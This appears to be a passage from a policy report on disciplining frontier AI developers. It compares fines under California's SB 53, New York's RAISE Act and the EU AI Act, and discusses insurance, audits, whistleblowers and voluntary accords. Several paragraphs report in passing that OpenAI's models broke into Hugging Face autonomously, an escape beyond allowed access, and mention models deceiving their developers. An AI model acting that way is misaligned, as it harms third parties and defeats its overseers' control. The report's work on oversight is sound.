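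Trout doubts that developers will voluntarily buy enough cover or that insurers will offer it, so Trout wants a law requiring it. The law would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more each. A developer could not use its own insurance company, which would have little reason to challenge its parent. Trout would prefer developers to form a jointly owned insurer, which could inspect them all and fund safety research that no single company wants to pay for.

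The first commercial nuclear reactors also could not get insurance until Congress intervened with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act caps what the industry must pay for an accident at the amount of insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap does not limit the harm an accident can cause.

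## Can informal sanctions replace legal penalties?

Nuclear insurance needed an act of Congress, and other kinds of private pressure may also need legal backing. There is still a case for relying mainly on informal sanctions to discipline AI developers, because legislators work slowly and cannot foresee every danger.

### Acting without a statute

Public pressure made OpenAI drop its restrictive exit terms in six days, while California took much longer to pass a frontier AI law. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires independent audits of frontier developers, but the requirement does not begin until January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

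Legislators also have to guess which failures will matter. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the threshold, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Amendments to the bill had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Critics, journalists and members of Congress could react to the break-in whether or not it met the law's definition.

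*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may lock in bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. It favors a law that mainly produces evidence for better rules later. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly prefers compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both approaches leave much of the punishment to people who read the disclosures.

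### Attention, evidence and candour

People who punish a company informally do not have to follow any rules, so their punishments are inconsistent. ChatGPT's users reacted more visibly to a military contract than to the break-in. A developer can lose business over a misleading headline and have nobody to appeal to, whereas a court hears the developer's defence and limits the penalty. A prosecutor can also pursue a dull failure, such as a missing test report, long after the public has lost interest.

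Outsiders cannot make a company hand over evidence either. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index did not answer the graders' survey, with little consequence beyond some lost marks. In the European Union, a developer can be fined solely for refusing a regulator's request for information, according to The Next Web.

Legal sanctions can punish candour, just as informal ones can. After OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a nonprofit and a law firm brought a class action against it under California's computer-fraud law. They argued that the company could not excuse itself by saying that its models had acted autonomously (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). But the law, unlike angry customers, can require every developer to disclose such incidents, so that an honest company no longer stands out.

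In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose confidential information. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major developer to seek changes to the law, which it had once opposed. The duty would also bind rivals that had made no voluntary commitments. But the proposed definition was narrow and would not cover an escape that threatened nobody's confidential information.

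### How large are the penalties?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $127,000 a minute. The last column below shows how long the company would take to bring in as much as the maximum fine at that rate.

| Law | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 | 8 minutes |
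| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 8 minutes, then 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | 11 days, if turnover were steady |

California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million, and New York cut its two maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Even 100 violations of the California law would cost Anthropic at most about 13 hours of revenue.

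The European fine is much larger, but rapid growth weakens it because the law bases the maximum on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was only $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $140 million, less than the company now takes in each day. A full year of revenue at the third quarter's rate would raise the maximum to about $2 billion.

Informal sanctions can exceed all of these fines. A 1% fall from Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading would have cost its shareholders $17.5 billion. But informal sanctions can also amount to nothing, as when British investors did not react to fines for harm to third parties.

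These fines matter less than the chance of exposure. In the earlier example, a developer gains $0.8 billion by skipping a promised test and has a 0.3 chance of being found out, which would cost it $2 billion. Adding a $1 million fine raises its expected loss by $0.3 million. Raising the chance of exposure by one percentage point adds $20 million, about 67 times as much. A $2 billion fine would deter the company by raising its expected loss to $1.2 billion, but no American state can impose one.

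A small fine may still harm a company by confirming that it broke the law. The law firm Steptoe warns developers that they could lose public goodwill as well as money if they break SB 53. OSHA's press releases worked similarly.

### How the law can help outsiders

Laws can repair several of the steps between a disclosure and a change in a company's conduct.

| Legal support | Step it repairs | Law that supplies it, at least in part |
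|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish in comparable form | Outsiders notice and understand the information | SB 53 |
| Liability for false statements | The information that comes out is true | SB 53, and securities law for statements to investors |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Information comes out even if managers would rather hide it | SB 53 and the Illinois law |
| Access for outside auditors | Audiences can judge which company is careless | The Illinois law, from 2028 |

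SB 53 only partly makes companies' reports comparable. Its findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", according to the text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law lists ten subjects that large developers' frameworks must cover, such as the security of unreleased model weights, but lets each company choose its own tests and thresholds. A reader can therefore confirm that two companies addressed a subject without learning which handled it better. The reporting duties also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company that achieves the same capabilities with less computing can avoid them. A state department must advise by January 2027 on whether to change this definition of a covered model.

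The law addresses the unannounced revisions that Zhu found. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days and justify it. The state can also fine these developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

Outsiders will learn less about accidents. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and its annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will omit the companies' names. Confidentiality may encourage fuller reports, as it did among nuclear operators, but customers won't be able to use the summaries to decide which developers to stop buying from.

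SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is also capped at $1 million.

Misleading investors can cost a company far more. US securities law lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue over a materially false prospectus, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the offering price, which totals about $93.5 billion for Anthropic's November sale, but only for losses that the falsehood caused. If the share price barely moves when investors learn of a hidden danger to third parties, the buyers can recover little.

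SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can bring their own lawsuits and recover their legal fees.

This protection has large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so someone who trains models may have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and the legislative analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection. The law's new protections also apply only when employees report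 to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, not when they talk to journalists or outside evaluators, so they help prosecutors more than the audiences that impose informal sanctions.

New York left whistleblower protection and outside audits out of its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included both, and according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, employees there will also get confidential reporting channels.

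Auditors can help readers judge which companies' reassuring documents to believe. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors interview staff and examine training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, under terms that protect trade secrets. It describes four levels of assurance, from level 1, which matches the best current practice, to level 4, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Findings at any level would expire when the facts behind them changed, which in AI might take only days.

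The Illinois law is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. If the auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. In September, California joined Connecticut and Virginia in creating a state-recognized system for independent verification of AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

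Auditors also have to be independent of the companies they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that a supervisory body be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Waiting periods could be hard to enforce in such a small field. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives incident reports.

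### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only when a company refuses to cooperate. They drew the options as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, where an official explains the problem and asks the company to fix it. The levels above it are warnings, civil fines, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, loss of the licence. The regulator eases off when the company cooperates.

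Persuasion works in this scheme because both sides know what penalties would follow a refusal. Punishing first would antagonize companies that were willing to comply, while persuasion alone would let a calculating company exploit the regulator. The regulator also needs penalties of intermediate severity, because one that can only send a letter or close the company will rarely dare to close anyone, and companies will realize this. INPO's private ranking of nuclear plants was also backed by a regulator that could shut down a plant.

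| Level | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | White House accord, voluntary review of new models | Code of practice |
| Formal demands | Developers must report serious incidents to California | Regulator can demand documents, evaluate models and require corrections |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Up to 3% of turnover |
| Criminal penalties | None in SB 53 | None in the rules for general-purpose models |
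| Stopping the activity | No licence to suspend | Regulator can restrict a model's access to the EU market |

The American enforcement pyramid has almost no legal penalties at its top. President Trump's June order on vetting new models relies on voluntary cooperation and states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The government has also kept the vetting framework confidential, so customers and investors cannot hold companies to it. In September, a coalition of advocates urged Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

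On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The accord gave the companies no penalty to impose on each other, though they have a reason to watch each other if one accident could hurt them all.

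The accord said that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Amodei had already said in 2024 that mandatory testing of powerful models would be needed within a year or so, according to Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*. Nearly two years later, he signed a voluntary agreement. An essay in Lawfare about an earlier draft of Trump's order had described voluntary measures as the ceiling of the administration's AI policy.

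SB 53 resembles another idea in *Responsive Regulation*, enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own safety rules and the state punishes it for breaking them. But Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a regulator to approve the rules first, and California doesn't require this. The federal government may also challenge or override some state laws, as the accounting firm KPMG (2026) warned in August.

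The federal government can impose heavier penalties, such as the supply-chain label it put on Anthropic, but no developer has faced a comparable federal penalty for weak safeguards.

The European Union has more of the upper levels. Its regulator, the AI Office, can commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Losing access to the European market could cost a developer more than the maximum fine. If it earned a fifth of its revenue there, a two-month ban would cost it about 3.3% of a year's revenue. But these powers are only four months old, and they do not let the EU stop a company from training a dangerous model in California.

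Unlike fines or boycotts, a licence requirement for training or releasing the most powerful models would let a government suspend a company's licence and so stop dangerous work before anyone was hurt, even if the company had little to lose. But a regulator that misjudged a model would delay useful products, and large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than start-ups.

### What buyers, investors and insurers could do

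In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, a study for the research organization RAND, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. They reviewed existing research, interviewed people in business and civil society, and drew on five tabletop exercises in which participants acted out scenarios.

The RAND study proposes that large buyers include safety criteria in their purchasing and that investors examine safety before they invest. Insurers and industry groups could also include safety in their checks. Developers with good practices would then find it easier to get contracts, funding and insurance, and common standards would spread from one market to another. The study also recommends that developers and cloud providers set up dedicated risk teams and write down their case that a system is safe.

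Companies could take these steps under existing laws, but Airbnb's choice of a cheap model, Vanguard's voting record and insurers' caution about AI suggest that many will not. People in a tabletop exercise can favour the safer supplier without paying its higher price.

Cibralic and colleagues present private action as a way to compensate for some gaps in government action and reinforce public policy, not as a replacement for law. Buyers and insurers can ask a developer for evidence as a condition of doing business, but they cannot demand it from a company they don't deal with, protect that company's whistleblowers, or halt its releases.

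Governments can also use their purchasing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that their contracts require audits and insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, with stricter terms in areas such as health and defence. This would influence any developer that wanted government business, but would have little effect on one that gave its models away, had investors willing to wait for returns, and bought no insurance.
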